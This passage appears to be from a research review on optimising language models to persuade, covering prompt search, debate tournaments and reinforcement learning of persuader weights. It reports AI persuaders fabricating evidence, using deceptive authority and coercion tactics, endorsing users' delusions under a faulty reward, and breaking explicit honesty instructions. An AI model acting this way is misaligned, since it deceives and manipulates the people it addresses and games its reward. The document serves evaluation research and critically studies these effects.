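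The two objectives can lead a search to select different arguments. Suppose that two arguments for Mercury both leave the receiver answering Venus. The first objective scores both at zero, so the optimiser cannot rank them on that question. A judge can still prefer one, which gives the optimiser a way to rank them, but the preferred argument may never change anyone's answer. Carro and colleagues found this kind of gap between rated quality and persuasive success.

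One compromise is to grade the first objective by replacing its 0 or 1 with the probability that the receiver gives to the assigned answer. If one argument raises the receiver's probability for Mercury from 2% to 10% and another raises it to 40%, a simple count treats both as failures, while the graded score ranks the second higher. This works only if the evaluator can read the receiver's probabilities.

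Scoring each prompt also requires model calls. Testing 100 prompts on 200 questions takes 20,000 calls to write the explanations and another 20,000 to read them, and optimisers differ largely in how they use a limited number of calls.

### Sampling many arguments and keeping the best

The simplest method, *best-of-N* sampling, leaves the prompt unchanged and runs only once. The persuader writes N arguments for the same answer, and a second model selects the one it predicts the judge will find most convincing.

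Suppose each argument has a 10% chance of convincing the receiver, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 16 arguments would work is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. A perfect selector would raise the persuasion rate from 10% to about 81%, while random selection would leave it at 10%. Real arguments for the same answer tend to share weaknesses, so the actual maximum is lower, and how close the evaluator gets to it depends on how well the selector predicts which arguments will convince the receiver.

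Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the selector in their 2024 experiments. Like the judge, it had no access to the story. They compared best-of-N with *critique-and-refinement*, in which a model writes several critiques of a draft, the selector picks the most helpful one, and the persuader uses it to revise the draft. Both methods made debaters more persuasive, but best-of-N had a larger effect. Combining the two was less effective than best-of-N alone for the same number of calls. Khan and colleagues infer that writing a useful critique is harder than recognising a good argument.

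With GPT-4-Turbo as debater, the gains levelled off after 16 samples. The 32-sample runs also used a higher temperature, which makes a model's output more varied and may have contributed to the plateau. The choice of underlying model mattered more than either method.

To measure the effect on truth, Khan and colleagues entered 20 debaters, built from four models, in a tournament and gave each one a rating for arguing the right answer and another for arguing the wrong one. Debaters were more persuasive when arguing the right answer, especially those with higher overall ratings. The researchers then had copies of the same debater argue against each other on new questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters were stronger. This also held for judges other than the model used for selection. Optimised debaters used more quotations that the checking tool could verify, which probably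 helped the side with the better evidence.

Consultants showed the reverse. As N rose, those defending wrong answers became more persuasive relative to those defending right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback had already made the models good at arguing for right answers and poor at arguing for wrong ones, so selection could improve arguments for wrong answers more, partly by finding deceptive approaches. An evaluator who assigns wrong answers to a lone persuader is running a consultancy, so the consultancy result applies, although it comes from 2023 models.

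Best-of-N has to start again with each new question. It also doesn't produce an instruction that an evaluator could read, edit or reuse, which is the main reason to search for a prompt instead.

### Rewriting the prompt after reading the failures

Some optimisers work from a written account of what went wrong. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe the best-known one, whose name is short for Genetic-Pareto. It divides the training questions into a feedback set and a selection set, and keeps a pool of prompts that at first contains only the seed. Each cycle has four steps:

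- GEPA picks a prompt from the pool and runs it on a small batch of feedback questions.
- A *reflection model* reads the prompt, the outputs, the scores and any written comments from the scorer. It works out which instructions helped or hurt, and writes a revised prompt.
- GEPA runs the revised prompt on the same batch, and discards it unless the average score has improved.
- A revision that passes goes through the whole selection set and joins the pool.

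When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

In a persuasion test, the written comments could include the receiver's reasons for rejecting an argument. If receivers kept rejecting the Mercury text because it ignored the atmosphere, the reflection model might add a general instruction to address the most obvious objection. A score of zero alone would not have revealed that objection. The method relies on receivers giving accurate reasons, but a receiver's stated reason may not be what decided its answer.

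The "Pareto" in the name refers to how GEPA picks the prompt to revise. Suppose prompt A persuades the receiver on questions 1, 2 and 3, prompt B only on question 4, and prompt C on questions 1 and 2. GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every question and better on one. It keeps B, which has the lowest average, because only B works on question 4. It then picks A or B at random, with A three times as likely because A leads on three questions and B on one. An optimiser that always revised the prompt with the best average would never return to B and would lose whatever B does differently.

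Agrawal and colleagues compared Pareto selection with two alternatives on four tasks, using the small model Qwen3 8B. Always revising the best prompt raised the average score by 6.1 points, a search that kept the top four prompts raised it by 5.1, and Pareto selection raised it by 12.4. Pareto selection seems well suited to persuasion, where an approach that fails on most questions may be the only one that works on a few.

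On six ordinary tasks, including mathematics, fact-checking and questions that require several documents, GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score from 45.2 to 54.9 and GPT-4.1 Mini's from 53.0 to 65.2. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, raised Qwen3 8B's average to 48.9 using 24,000 runs per task, while GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100. Reinforcement learning did better than GEPA on one of the six tasks, competition mathematics problems.

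Prompt optimisation improves newer models less on some tasks. Giummarra and colleagues ran GEPA on two reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different passages, GEPA did not improve on a one-line prompt for either model. The original GEPA paper had reported gains of 20 and 31 points on HotpotQA, but with older models that also had to search for the passages. Giummarra and colleagues explain such results by *headroom*, the difference between the current score and the best score that any wording could achieve. In persuasion, headroom is small if the receiver accepts bare assertions or if no argument would persuade it.

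None of these tasks involved persuading anyone, but Agrawal and colleagues ran one search with the score reversed, so that GEPA looked for an addition to the prompt that would make a model fail. The addition could not contradict the task or remove any information needed to solve it. GEPA inserted irrelevant trivia, and GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 competition problems dropped from 76% to 10%. Most of the model's replies ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction where the answer should have been, so it had not been persuaded of wrong answers. Counting every failure to give the right answer as successful persuasion would have made this look like a large success. The first objective excludes such failures because it counts only the assigned answer.

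### A search that rewards agreement with false beliefs

The GEPA experiment closest to a persuasion test is one on flattery. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) gave the optimiser a deliberately faulty objective. Simulated users asked the model Qwen3-30B-A3B whether a delusional idea was true, such as that new streetlights were there to watch them. Notes on past conversations showed whether each user trusted or doubted AI. The model earned its score by answering doubtful users sensibly and agreeing with trusting ones.

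GEPA found prompts that exploited the difference. The prompts that produced the most agreement usually stated the strategy plainly. In one rewarded reply, the model told the user to trust their instincts and cited a precise statistic from what looks like an invented study.

This tests whether a model will endorse a false belief that users already hold, which is easier than creating one. A judge model scored the replies but did not measure whether anyone's mind had changed. Several of the findings should still matter to someone optimising a persuader.

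Biddulph and Carroll used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as reflection models, and found that they tended not to propose exploitative strategies until explicitly instructed to. A search for persuasive arguments could stall for the same reason, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the receiver was hard to persuade.

Readable prompts also let researchers test what a passage does by deleting it. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete the parts of each optimised prompt that described the exploit. The exploit became less frequent, and the replies improved by the standards the researchers actually cared about. In a persuasion test, an evaluator could delete an instruction to invent evidence, run the prompt again, and see how much of the gain depended on fabrication. Biddulph and Carroll also shortened prompts by removing one set of passages after another and retesting,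 and found that many passages contributed nothing to the score.

However, a persuader may use dishonest methods even when its prompt does not explicitly tell it to. In an early version of another task, the model misbehaved regardless of its prompt, so the optimised prompts did not have to mention the misbehaviour. A persuader that fabricates evidence by default would likewise need no instruction to do so. In rare cases, prompts also produced the exploit indirectly, in ways a reader could easily miss.

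GEPA tended to score below reinforcement learning. In two of the three tasks, no prompt fully matched it, although reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model. If a prompt search fails to persuade a receiver, a more powerful method might still succeed.

### Better prompts from false feedback

An experiment on related optimisers gives reason to doubt the suggestion, in the account of GEPA above, that a prompt improves because the reflection model has understood what went wrong.

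These optimisers treat written feedback as a *textual gradient*. In machine learning, a gradient is a list of numbers that shows how to change each weight to reduce the error. In the textual version, a language model describes how an answer should change, then how the prompt should change to produce that change, and then rewrites the prompt. If the analogy held, false feedback would push the prompt in the wrong direction.

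Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested the effect of replacing the right answers in the training data with wrong ones. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three data sets: graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operations. The wrong answers did not significantly reduce accuracy on any of the three. The main comparisons, with 30 runs each, had about a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, so they could have missed a smaller loss. A second group, with five runs each, had only a 12% chance, so those comparisons provide little evidence.

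Melcer and colleagues think the optimiser mostly improved general habits, such as reasoning step by step or keeping within the length limit. The reflection model can suggest these without having the right answer to any question. Consistent with this, asking a model to improve the prompt without any training examples raised accuracy on two of the three data sets.

Melcer and colleagues also traced one very successful prompt for the logic puzzles back to its origin. Some of the puzzles have no definite solution, so the right answer is "unknown", but during training the model gave that answer too often. A second model, acting as critic, responded to one such reply with the false claim that all three characters the puzzle asked about were telling the truth. In fact, the status of one character was undecidable. The optimiser turned the criticism into a firm instruction never to accept "unknown"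 as an answer. The instruction was wrong, but it raised the score because "unknown" is rarely correct. They call this *prevalence hacking*. When the feedback used the true answers, the optimiser wrote softer and more accurate advice, which the model tended not to follow.

None of this work involved persuasion, but the same problem applies there. An optimiser might generate the explanation that its new prompt works by anticipating objections, when the real cause is longer arguments or a persuader that no longer refuses. The evaluator can check by rerunning the search with the scores randomly shuffled among the arguments. If the persuasion rate rises just as much, the optimiser has learned nothing specific about the receiver. The evaluator can also test each section of the winning prompt separately, which is how Melcer and colleagues found the instruction about "unknown".

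Their results also show why the number of attempts matters. On the logic puzzles, an optimiser that generated five new prompts at each step and kept the best did significantly better than one that accepted every revision. An optimiser that generated only one new prompt at each step, and rejected it if it was worse, did not significantly outperform the one that accepted every revision. The benefit therefore seems to have come from trying more prompts. Evaluators comparing two search methods should give each the same number of attempts.

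### Evolving debate strategies: DebateQD

Evolutionary optimisers keep a population of prompts, remove the weak ones, and have a language model write variations, called mutations, on the rest. *Tournament of Prompts* (2025) introduced a version that uses debate only to score the prompts. It pairs prompts at random and holds a debate over which one produced the better response to a task. Winners gain Elo points, and the highest-rated prompts survive alongside some new ones.

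Reedi and colleagues built DebateQD, a system that optimises prompts for winning debates. It is the most direct test of prompt optimisation for persuasion among the methods described here. "QD" stands for quality-diversity, a type of search that looks for good solutions of several different kinds instead of one best solution.

The population starts with 35 short prompts, five in each of seven families: rationality, social proof, authority, liking, emotional appeal, deception and inept persuasion. The deception family covers exaggeration, invented data and outright lying. Some prompts fit their families poorly. Several in the emotional family only give the debater a personal history, and some in the social-proof family state an opinion on an unrelated subject.

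Like Khan and colleagues, the researchers used hard questions from QuALITY about stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Each question had the right answer and one wrong answer, taken from the next option in the data set's order. Khan and colleagues had picked a highly plausible wrong answer, so some of the wrong answers in DebateQD may have been harder to defend. The training and test sets had 3, 5, 10 or 100 questions each.

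Each argument in the debates could be up to 150 words long, and a whole transcript up to 600. The debaters had no tool for verifying quotations, so the judge could not tell a real quotation from an invented one.

DebateQD uses a Swiss-style tournament, a format common in chess, which pairs each prompt with the closest-ranked opponent it has not yet faced. Six rounds are enough for 35 prompts, so the tournament takes about a hundred matches instead of the 595 needed for every prompt to face every other.

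Two prompts debate each other four times, so that each argues the right answer once as first speaker and once as second, and does the same with the wrong answer. After each debate, the judge must reply with a single digit identifying the winner. The program records the probability that the judge gave to each side, takes its logarithm, and adds up each prompt's four results. The prompt with the higher total wins the match. DebateQD then calculates Elo ratings from the whole match record, starting every prompt at 400.

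The system discards the lower-rated half of the prompts in each family. A language model then reads the remaining prompts and writes new ones of up to 200 words in the same persuasive style. Over 20 generations, the system goes through about 385 prompts.

DebateQD removes the *best* prompts from the inept family instead of the worst, so this family should get steadily worse. Its average rating fell below 300, while the other families' ratings rose. This confirms that the judge could tell very bad debating from the rest, which is a basic requirement of the method. It doesn't show that the judge could make fine distinctions between competent prompts.

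### Evolution against simple generation

To test whether evolution added anything, Reedi and colleagues compared it with a baseline called StaticGen. A language model was given three example prompts from each family and wrote as many new ones as evolution had produced, with no feedback on which ones worked. Excluding the inept family, the average rating was 412 for StaticGen and 544 for DebateQD. Under the usual Elo formula, a prompt rated 132 points higher than its opponent should win about 68% of the time.

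The paper describes this gap as an increase of 32%, but Elo ratings have no natural zero, so only the difference in points is meaningful. Even that difference is meaningful only if the two sets of prompts played each other or a common set of opponents, because separate tournaments have separate scales. The paper specifies the same debate rules and budget for both sets, but doesn't describe matches between them. If each set played only within itself, the inept family could account for part of the gap. Evolution is designed to make that family worse, which gives its rivals easier wins, and StaticGen has no such process.

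The comparison with StaticGen also doesn't show how DebateQD would perform against best-of-N as Khan and colleagues used it. StaticGen samples strategies, whereas Khan and colleagues sampled finished arguments and picked the best one for each question. Reedi and colleagues describe the two methods as similar in spirit and conclude that DebateQD outperforms earlier methods of this type. To support that conclusion, they would have to give a plain prompt the same number of model calls as DebateQD and let a selector choose among the resulting arguments.

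Evolution also produced more varied prompts. Reedi and colleagues converted each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average distance between pairs of embeddings was 0.366 for DebateQD and 0.296 for StaticGen. Some of this variety probably comes from the family structure, which stops any one style from taking over. Prompts within a family could still become very alike. In one deception lineage whose opening lines the paper prints, all five surviving prompts began in nearly the same way by generation 20.

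The prompts also got longer. In a run with the largest model, those in the rationality family went from about 10 words to more than 200. Reedi and colleagues offer several explanations: longer prompts can hold more specific instructions, judges tend to favour longer text, and models that repeatedly rewrite a text may drift towards a certain length. The cap on argument length limits the effect of the judges' preference but doesn't remove it, since a prompt can still lead the persuader to use its full allowance.

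### When deception took the lead

The deception family led the rationality family in the last two of the 20 generations. This is the result most likely to alarm a reader, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a single run, with the 7-billion-parameter model and 100 questions. The rationality family had improved fastest in that run, averaging more than 750 points by generation 16, and such a short lead could easily be noise.

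The family name may also mislead, because it reflects only where a prompt started. In the printed lineage, the seeds call for various forms of dishonesty, but the evolved prompts mostly tell the debater to present itself as a leading expert and to claim broad agreement among other experts, which are the tactics of the authority and social-proof families. These tactics are deceptive when the expertise and agreement don't exist, as would normally be the case here, but they are very different from inventing events in the story. Nobody checked how often the resulting arguments contained false statements.

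If deception did win, the lack of a quotation tool may have helped, since Khan and colleagues had found that lying was easier without one. In DebateQD, the opponent had read the story and could object to an invented quotation, but the judge could not check which debater was right.

### Ratings that mix right and wrong answers

Each prompt was used to argue for both the right and the wrong answer, and its rating combines the two. A high rating therefore doesn't show that a prompt is good at defending wrong answers.

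Suppose prompt A faces prompt B in a match. When A has the right answer, the judge gives A a probability of 76% and B 24%. When A has the wrong answer, A gets 30% and B 70%. A wins the match whether the program adds the probabilities or their logarithms. Now suppose each prompt defends the wrong answer against the same third opponent, and A gets 24% while B gets 36%. B is the better choice for producing persuasive wrong explanations, but DebateQD might well eliminate it because it lost the match to A, whose strength with right answers outweighed its weakness with wrong ones.

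Averaging over both sides suited the researchers' goal of finding generally good debating strategies. An evaluator interested in wrong answers could keep the tournament but calculate a separate rating for each side, as Khan and colleagues did. Better still, the program could select strategies by their wrong-side rating and use the right-side rating as the correct-side control.

All the debaters, judges and mutation models in DebateQD came from the Qwen 2.5 family, so differences between model families can't explain the results. But the evolved prompts may exploit tendencies specific to Qwen judges. Prompts can transfer between models on ordinary tasks. In the GEPA experiments, prompts optimised with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points. There the new model only had to follow the instructions, while a persuasive prompt must also produce text that convinces a new judge.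 DebateQD did not test this with a judge from another family.

### Elo and judge accuracy

Reedi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.892 between a prompt's Elo rating and the judge's accuracy on test questions. They take this as evidence, though relatively weak, that optimising for persuasion leads to more truthful outcomes.

The correlation between rating and accuracy comes from one condition, the 7-billion-parameter model with ten questions, and it includes the inept family. Prompts that produce incoherent arguments lose debates and give the judge little help in finding the right answer. A cluster of them at the bottom of the chart can create a strong correlation even if rating and accuracy are unrelated among the competent prompts. The correlation within the other six families would be far more informative.

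The paper defines judge accuracy using debates between two copies of the same debater. The right side can therefore use any technique that helps the wrong side, and it also has better evidence. When there is only one persuader, no opponent can present that evidence, and Khan and colleagues found that greater persuasiveness lowered accuracy in this setting. The correlation is therefore no reason to trust explanations that a receiver reads without hearing an opponent.

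### Does persuasion generalise better than truth?

The paper's main claim is that optimising for persuasion generalises better than optimising for truth. Reedi and colleagues ran a second version of DebateQD in which pairs of prompts worked as a team. The two debaters still argued for opposite answers, but the team scored when the judge chose the correct answer. For the 15 highest-rated entries in each version, the researchers calculated the generalisation gap, which is accuracy on training questions minus accuracy on test questions. The table shows the average gaps in percentage points.

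| Questions in each set | 7B: persuasion / truth | 32B: persuasion / truth | 72B: persuasion / truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.3 / 11.7 | 1.5 / 3.3 | −7.1 / 2.6 |
| 5 | −2.8 / 4.7 | −1.9 / 0.0 | −2.3 / −6.0 |
| 10 | −1.1 / 4.8 | 0.0 / 2.5 | −0.7 / 2.3 |
| 100 | −0.4 / 0.2 | −0.3 / −1.9 | −0.4 / 2.8 |

The number is lower for persuasion in 10 of the 12 conditions. Reedi's bachelor's thesis on the same experiments, *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, reports a statistically significant advantage in 8.

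A lower number isn't always better. The −7.1 for the largest model means accuracy was seven points higher on the test questions than on the training questions. The three test questions were probably easier, since learning from the training questions is unlikely to cause this. With so few questions, a single hard one can change the result a lot. The confidence intervals don't reflect this because they come from resampling the 15 top entries and treat the questions as fixed. The largest difference in the table, 13.9 points, is from a condition with three questions. With 100 questions, no gap is larger than three points, and the truth version has the lower number for the 32-billion-parameter model.

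How the two versions select winners could also produce the pattern. The truth tournament keeps the teams that led the judge to the right answers on the training questions, so their accuracy on those questions is bound to look inflated. The persuasion tournament ignores the answer key, so it should inflate training accuracy less. Its gap between training and test accuracy could therefore be smaller even if its prompts were no better on new questions. On test accuracy, which is the fairer comparison, Reedi and colleagues report the more modest finding that persuasion often matched or exceeded truth.

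## Training the persuader's weights, and what optimisation rewards

A prompt optimiser searches over instructions, so it can find only arguments that the persuader will already write when given the right instruction. Training the persuader's weights changes what it writes in response to the same instruction. This can produce stronger arguments, but it also makes the source of their strength harder to identify.

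The usual method is reinforcement learning. The persuader writes several arguments, a receiver reads each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the high-scoring arguments more likely. Two simpler methods also appear in persuasion research. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate arguments that have already worked. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of arguments, one that persuaded the receiver and one that failed, and makes the model more likely to write the first kind.

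### Prompt or weights

| | Optimising the prompt | Training the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Calls to existing models, often a few thousand per task | Graphics processors for the training, more to host the receiver, and usually many more runs |
| Access | Any model that accepts instructions | The persuader's weights, or a fine-tuning service from its developer |
| Result | A text that the evaluator can read and edit | Changed numbers, which the evaluator has to study through the model's output |
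| Strength | Limited to what instructions can elicit | Often greater, above all against the receiver used in training |

Training a persuader need not take extravagant hardware. Wei and colleagues trained persuaders of 4 and 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia H100 processors for their courtroom experiments, and used two more to run the receiver. Access to weights is a greater constraint, because the developers of the most capable models rarely release them. An evaluator can work around this by training a small open model and testing its arguments on larger ones, or by leaving the persuader's weights unchanged and training a second model to pick its best arguments.

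Training the persuader makes most sense when a prompt search has stalled and the evaluator suspects that the receiver is weaker than the search suggests. It is also the only way to learn what training for persuasion does to a model, which matters because developers now train models for tasks such as negotiation.

### How much stronger a trained persuader is

Kim and Cho (2025), in *GOODLIAR*, compared a trained persuader with a prompted one. They trained the 3.8-billion-parameter model Phi-3-mini to argue against five basic principles, such as that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. A frozen copy of the same model acted as the receiver. An argument earned one point if the receiver then denied the principle and half a point if it answered "I don't know". The prompted persuader was a larger model that argued against the principle, got the receiver to explain why it still accepted the principle,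 and argued against that explanation.

Across three receivers, the trained persuader's arguments led to a denial 84% of the time on average, compared with 67% for arguments from prompted models. For GPT-4o-mini alone, which wasn't used in the training, the published results average 53% and 33%. A small trained model therefore outdid much larger prompted ones. However, Kim and Cho generated 1,000 arguments for each principle and built their test material from the best three, so selection contributed to the result as well as training. A denial also didn't always affect the receiver's other answers. GPT-3.5 denied the principle about A, B and C every time, yet it got only about 5% to 11% more of the related questions wrong.

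The choice of reward can matter as much as training itself. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a persuader that was rewarded during the conversation, based on probes of a simulated receiver's belief, instead of once at the end. It substantially outperformed both prompted models and models trained only on the outcome, and it kept this advantage with receivers it had not trained with. It also learned to find out what the receiver thought before arguing.

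Training doesn't always beat a good instruction, though. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to teach three open models to choose a suitable strategy for each false claim. Each claim changed one detail of a fact, such as moving a writer's workplace from Munich to Paris. The persuader wrote arguments for 3,000 training claims using eleven psychological strategies, and was then trained with DPO on pairs of successful and failed arguments. Each model was its own receiver. The table shows persuasion rates in percent on 1,919 held-out claims.

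| Model | Untrained, no strategy named | Trained, no strategy named | Untrained, best strategy named in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.0 | 30.2 | 41.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44.4 | 40.8 | 55.3 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 68.1 | 69.6 | 76.1 |

Naming a strategy in the prompt raised the rate by 8 to 13 points, while training without a named strategy changed it by −3.6 to +1.6 points. The third column slightly overstates the gain from naming a strategy, because it reports the best of eleven strategies, chosen using the test claims themselves. But using just one of them, writing that is especially easy to process, would still have beaten the trained model in all three rows.

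Ju and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the strategies that the models chose for themselves. Llama's appeals to authority rose only from 6% to 6.8% of its arguments (131 of 1,919), although the published percentage for the second figure is 68%. Its main strategy stayed the same and still appeared in about two thirds of its arguments. Falcon changed more, with flattery falling from 29% to 18% of its arguments.

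### The Old Bailey experiments

Wei and colleagues asked how a persuader's methods change when its only reward is the receiver's belief. They used a data set from *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) that contains trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each case has a short background and a numbered list of evidence. They trained on 1,121 cases and kept 100 for testing.

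The persuader plays the prosecutor and sees all the evidence. The receiver, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays a juror and sees only what the prosecutor presents. They exchange three rounds of messages, and after each one the juror states a probability that the defendant is guilty. If μ₀ is the probability at the start and μ₃ the probability after the third round, then

reward = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 × (score for following the required format)

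A neutral juror starts with a belief in guilt of 0.5, and a stubborn one starts at 0.1. Against the stubborn juror, training raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter persuader and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8-billion one. The largest possible shift from 0.1 is 0.9, so the trained persuaders left the juror almost certain of guilt on average.

The prosecutors fabricated about one claim per game before training and more than six after 100 training steps. In one case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note that was not in the evidence, and surveillance video from a public house, although the trial took place before the First World War. It also urged the juror to accept a probability of guilt above 90%. Wei and colleagues call this last tactic *belief coercion*, meaning that the persuader dictates the conclusion. They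 class it as one of 11 misaligned strategies and list 31 legitimate ones.

The fabrication carried over to two tasks that the models had not been trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice, both taken from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025). The larger persuader's fabrications more than doubled on these tasks.

The prosecutor in these experiments argues for conviction whether or not the defendant was guilty, unlike a persuader who is always assigned a wrong answer, so a rise in the juror's belief in guilt may be a move towards the truth. The results show how training changes a persuader's methods, but they don't measure how often it persuades the juror of something false.

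The prosecutor's prompt told it to be honest about what it presented, so the fabrications violated an explicit instruction. The juror's prompt said that the prosecutor might withhold evidence but that whatever evidence it revealed was "always true", so the juror had no reason to doubt an invented witness or document.

The fabrication counts come from the same model that played the juror, now acting as an auditor and given the evidence list. It counted only specific, checkable inventions, such as a named person, an object or a date, and left out doubtful cases. Doctoral students reviewed its verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them. Agreement may have been higher because they reviewed the auditor's verdicts instead of making their own. The sample included untrained persuaders and persuaders trained with a penalty for misconduct, but not the persuaders trained on belief alone, which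 fabricated the most.

### Deception or failure to recognise an invention

A trained persuader might still be able to identify the surveillance video as invented, or it might have become less able to identify what the evidence list contains. To test which was true, Wei and colleagues collected 100 fabricated claims from each of three stages of training (the start, step 50 and step 100) and had the model from each stage judge all three sets.

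They asked the model in two ways whether the claim was a true fact about the case. In the direct version, the model saw the case, the evidence list and the claim. In the in-role version, it first saw the trial up to the point just before the fabrication, then the judge interrupted with the same question and required a truthful answer for the record. If the model rejects a claim when asked directly but uses it in court, that looks like deception. If it accepts the claim even when asked directly, it has probably failed to recognise that the claim was invented.

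The models accepted more fabrications when in role, and more as training went on. But any given version of the model spotted later fabrications more easily than earlier ones. Training evidently made the fabrications cruder and the persuader less able to notice them.

The test doesn't show how much the model was deceiving the juror and how much it was failing to recognise false claims. A deceptive model might keep up the pretence when the judge interrupts, and the in-role test would then count a lie as an honest error. Every claim in the test was also false, so a model that had become more inclined to answer "true" would get the same results as one that had become worse at telling true from false. Adding real evidence to the test would help distinguish these last two possibilities.

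A further experiment suggests that ignorance was not the main cause. Wei and colleagues also trained the persuader to label claims as real or invented. Its accuracy became nearly perfect, but the number of misaligned strategies per game hardly changed. A persuader can evidently learn to recognise invented claims when questioned and still use them in its arguments.

### What it costs to make the persuader honest

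The simplest remedy was to list all 42 strategies in the prompt and forbid the 11 misaligned ones. Before any reinforcement learning, this reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6% for the smaller persuader and 14% for the larger one. Fine-tuning on arguments in which the auditor had found no misaligned strategies reduced the number further, by up to 45%. Most of the benefit disappeared once the models were trained with a reward for belief alone. In some cases, the persuader correctly identified the forbidden strategies in its written reasoning but still used them in its speech.

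Changing the reward was more effective. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned strategy that the auditor found, so a strategy had to raise the juror's belief by more than 0.3 to be worth using. The table gives the results after 200 steps, with the smaller persuader first.

| Starting point | Reduction in misaligned strategies | Increase in belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy list in the prompt | 56.7% / 55.3% | 27.3% / 26.0% |
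| The same, plus fine-tuning on clean arguments by GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1% / 60.5% | 31.0% / 48.5% |

Training on belief alone had increased the shift by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger, so honesty reduced the gain in persuasiveness by well over half. Still, the persuaders in the second row reached a balance between persuasion and misconduct similar to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. The methods ranked similarly when the persuader had 14 billion parameters and when DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the juror.

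The penalty worked better on coercion than on distortions such as fabrication, possibly because the formula counts each type of strategy only once per game. A prosecutor that has already invented one witness can invent five more without increasing the penalty. Penalising each fabricated claim would fix this. Any such penalty also trains the persuader against one particular auditor, so the evaluator should measure the result with a different one.

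### Training on an audience's approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar but weaker pattern when they trained models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Two 8-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, wrote pairs of messages about the same product, candidate or news story. Twenty simulated readers chose between the messages, and the models then trained on those the majority preferred. In one version, the models also learned to predict the readers' comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

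With each training method, misconduct rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of misconduct. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. In the run with the 6.3-point gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, from 2.28% of messages to 2.41%.

Training can increase persuasiveness and falsehood together, but either can also rise without a noticeable rise in the other. The clearest case of both rising is Qwen on social media. After training with readers' comments, its posts won 57.5% of comparisons with the untrained model's posts, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's posts won 52.4%, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. On the sales task, training on the preferred pitches alone increased Qwen's misrepresentation by more than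 half without making its pitches noticeably more successful.

### Political persuasion and factual accuracy

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study with human receivers. Almost 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom took part, and 19 models tried to change their views on 707 political issues. The persuasive effect is the difference in agreement, on a scale of 0 to 100, between people who had a persuasive conversation with a model and a control group who did not.

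Hackenburg and colleagues tested two kinds of training on open models. Supervised fine-tuning on 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant. They also trained a reward model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. The persuader then wrote at least 12 versions of every reply, and the reward model picked one. This added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3. This method is best-of-N sampling with a trained selector, so it also works on models with closed weights, but it added only 0.6 points to their baseline of 9.8.

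A plain instruction worked about as well. The most effective of eight prompts, an instruction to focus on facts and evidence, raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Prompts to use moral reframing or draw out a person's own experiences did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

The conditions that were more persuasive generally involved more factual claims, and a larger share of those claims were wrong. With the fact-based prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. The share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Selection by the reward model lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. Fine-tuning, which had not made the models more persuasive, raised it by 4.9 points.

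The false claims may have been a by-product of making more claims. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion across all conditions once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims. They also instructed one model, Llama-3.1-405B, to use fabricated information. Its persuasive effect was 0.7 points smaller than with the ordinary fact-based prompt, a difference small enough to be chance. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, so this was a weak test of whether falsehood helps persuasion.

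Later work also suggests that the quantity of text matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI only when it had to write at human speed and in messages of human length.

### Falsehood, or the cheapest way to move the receiver

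Optimisation seems to favour whatever persuades the receiver most easily, and making up claims is often easy. This explanation fits the results better than the idea that false claims persuade better than true ones simply because they are false. If that were so, optimisation would always push a model towards falsehood.

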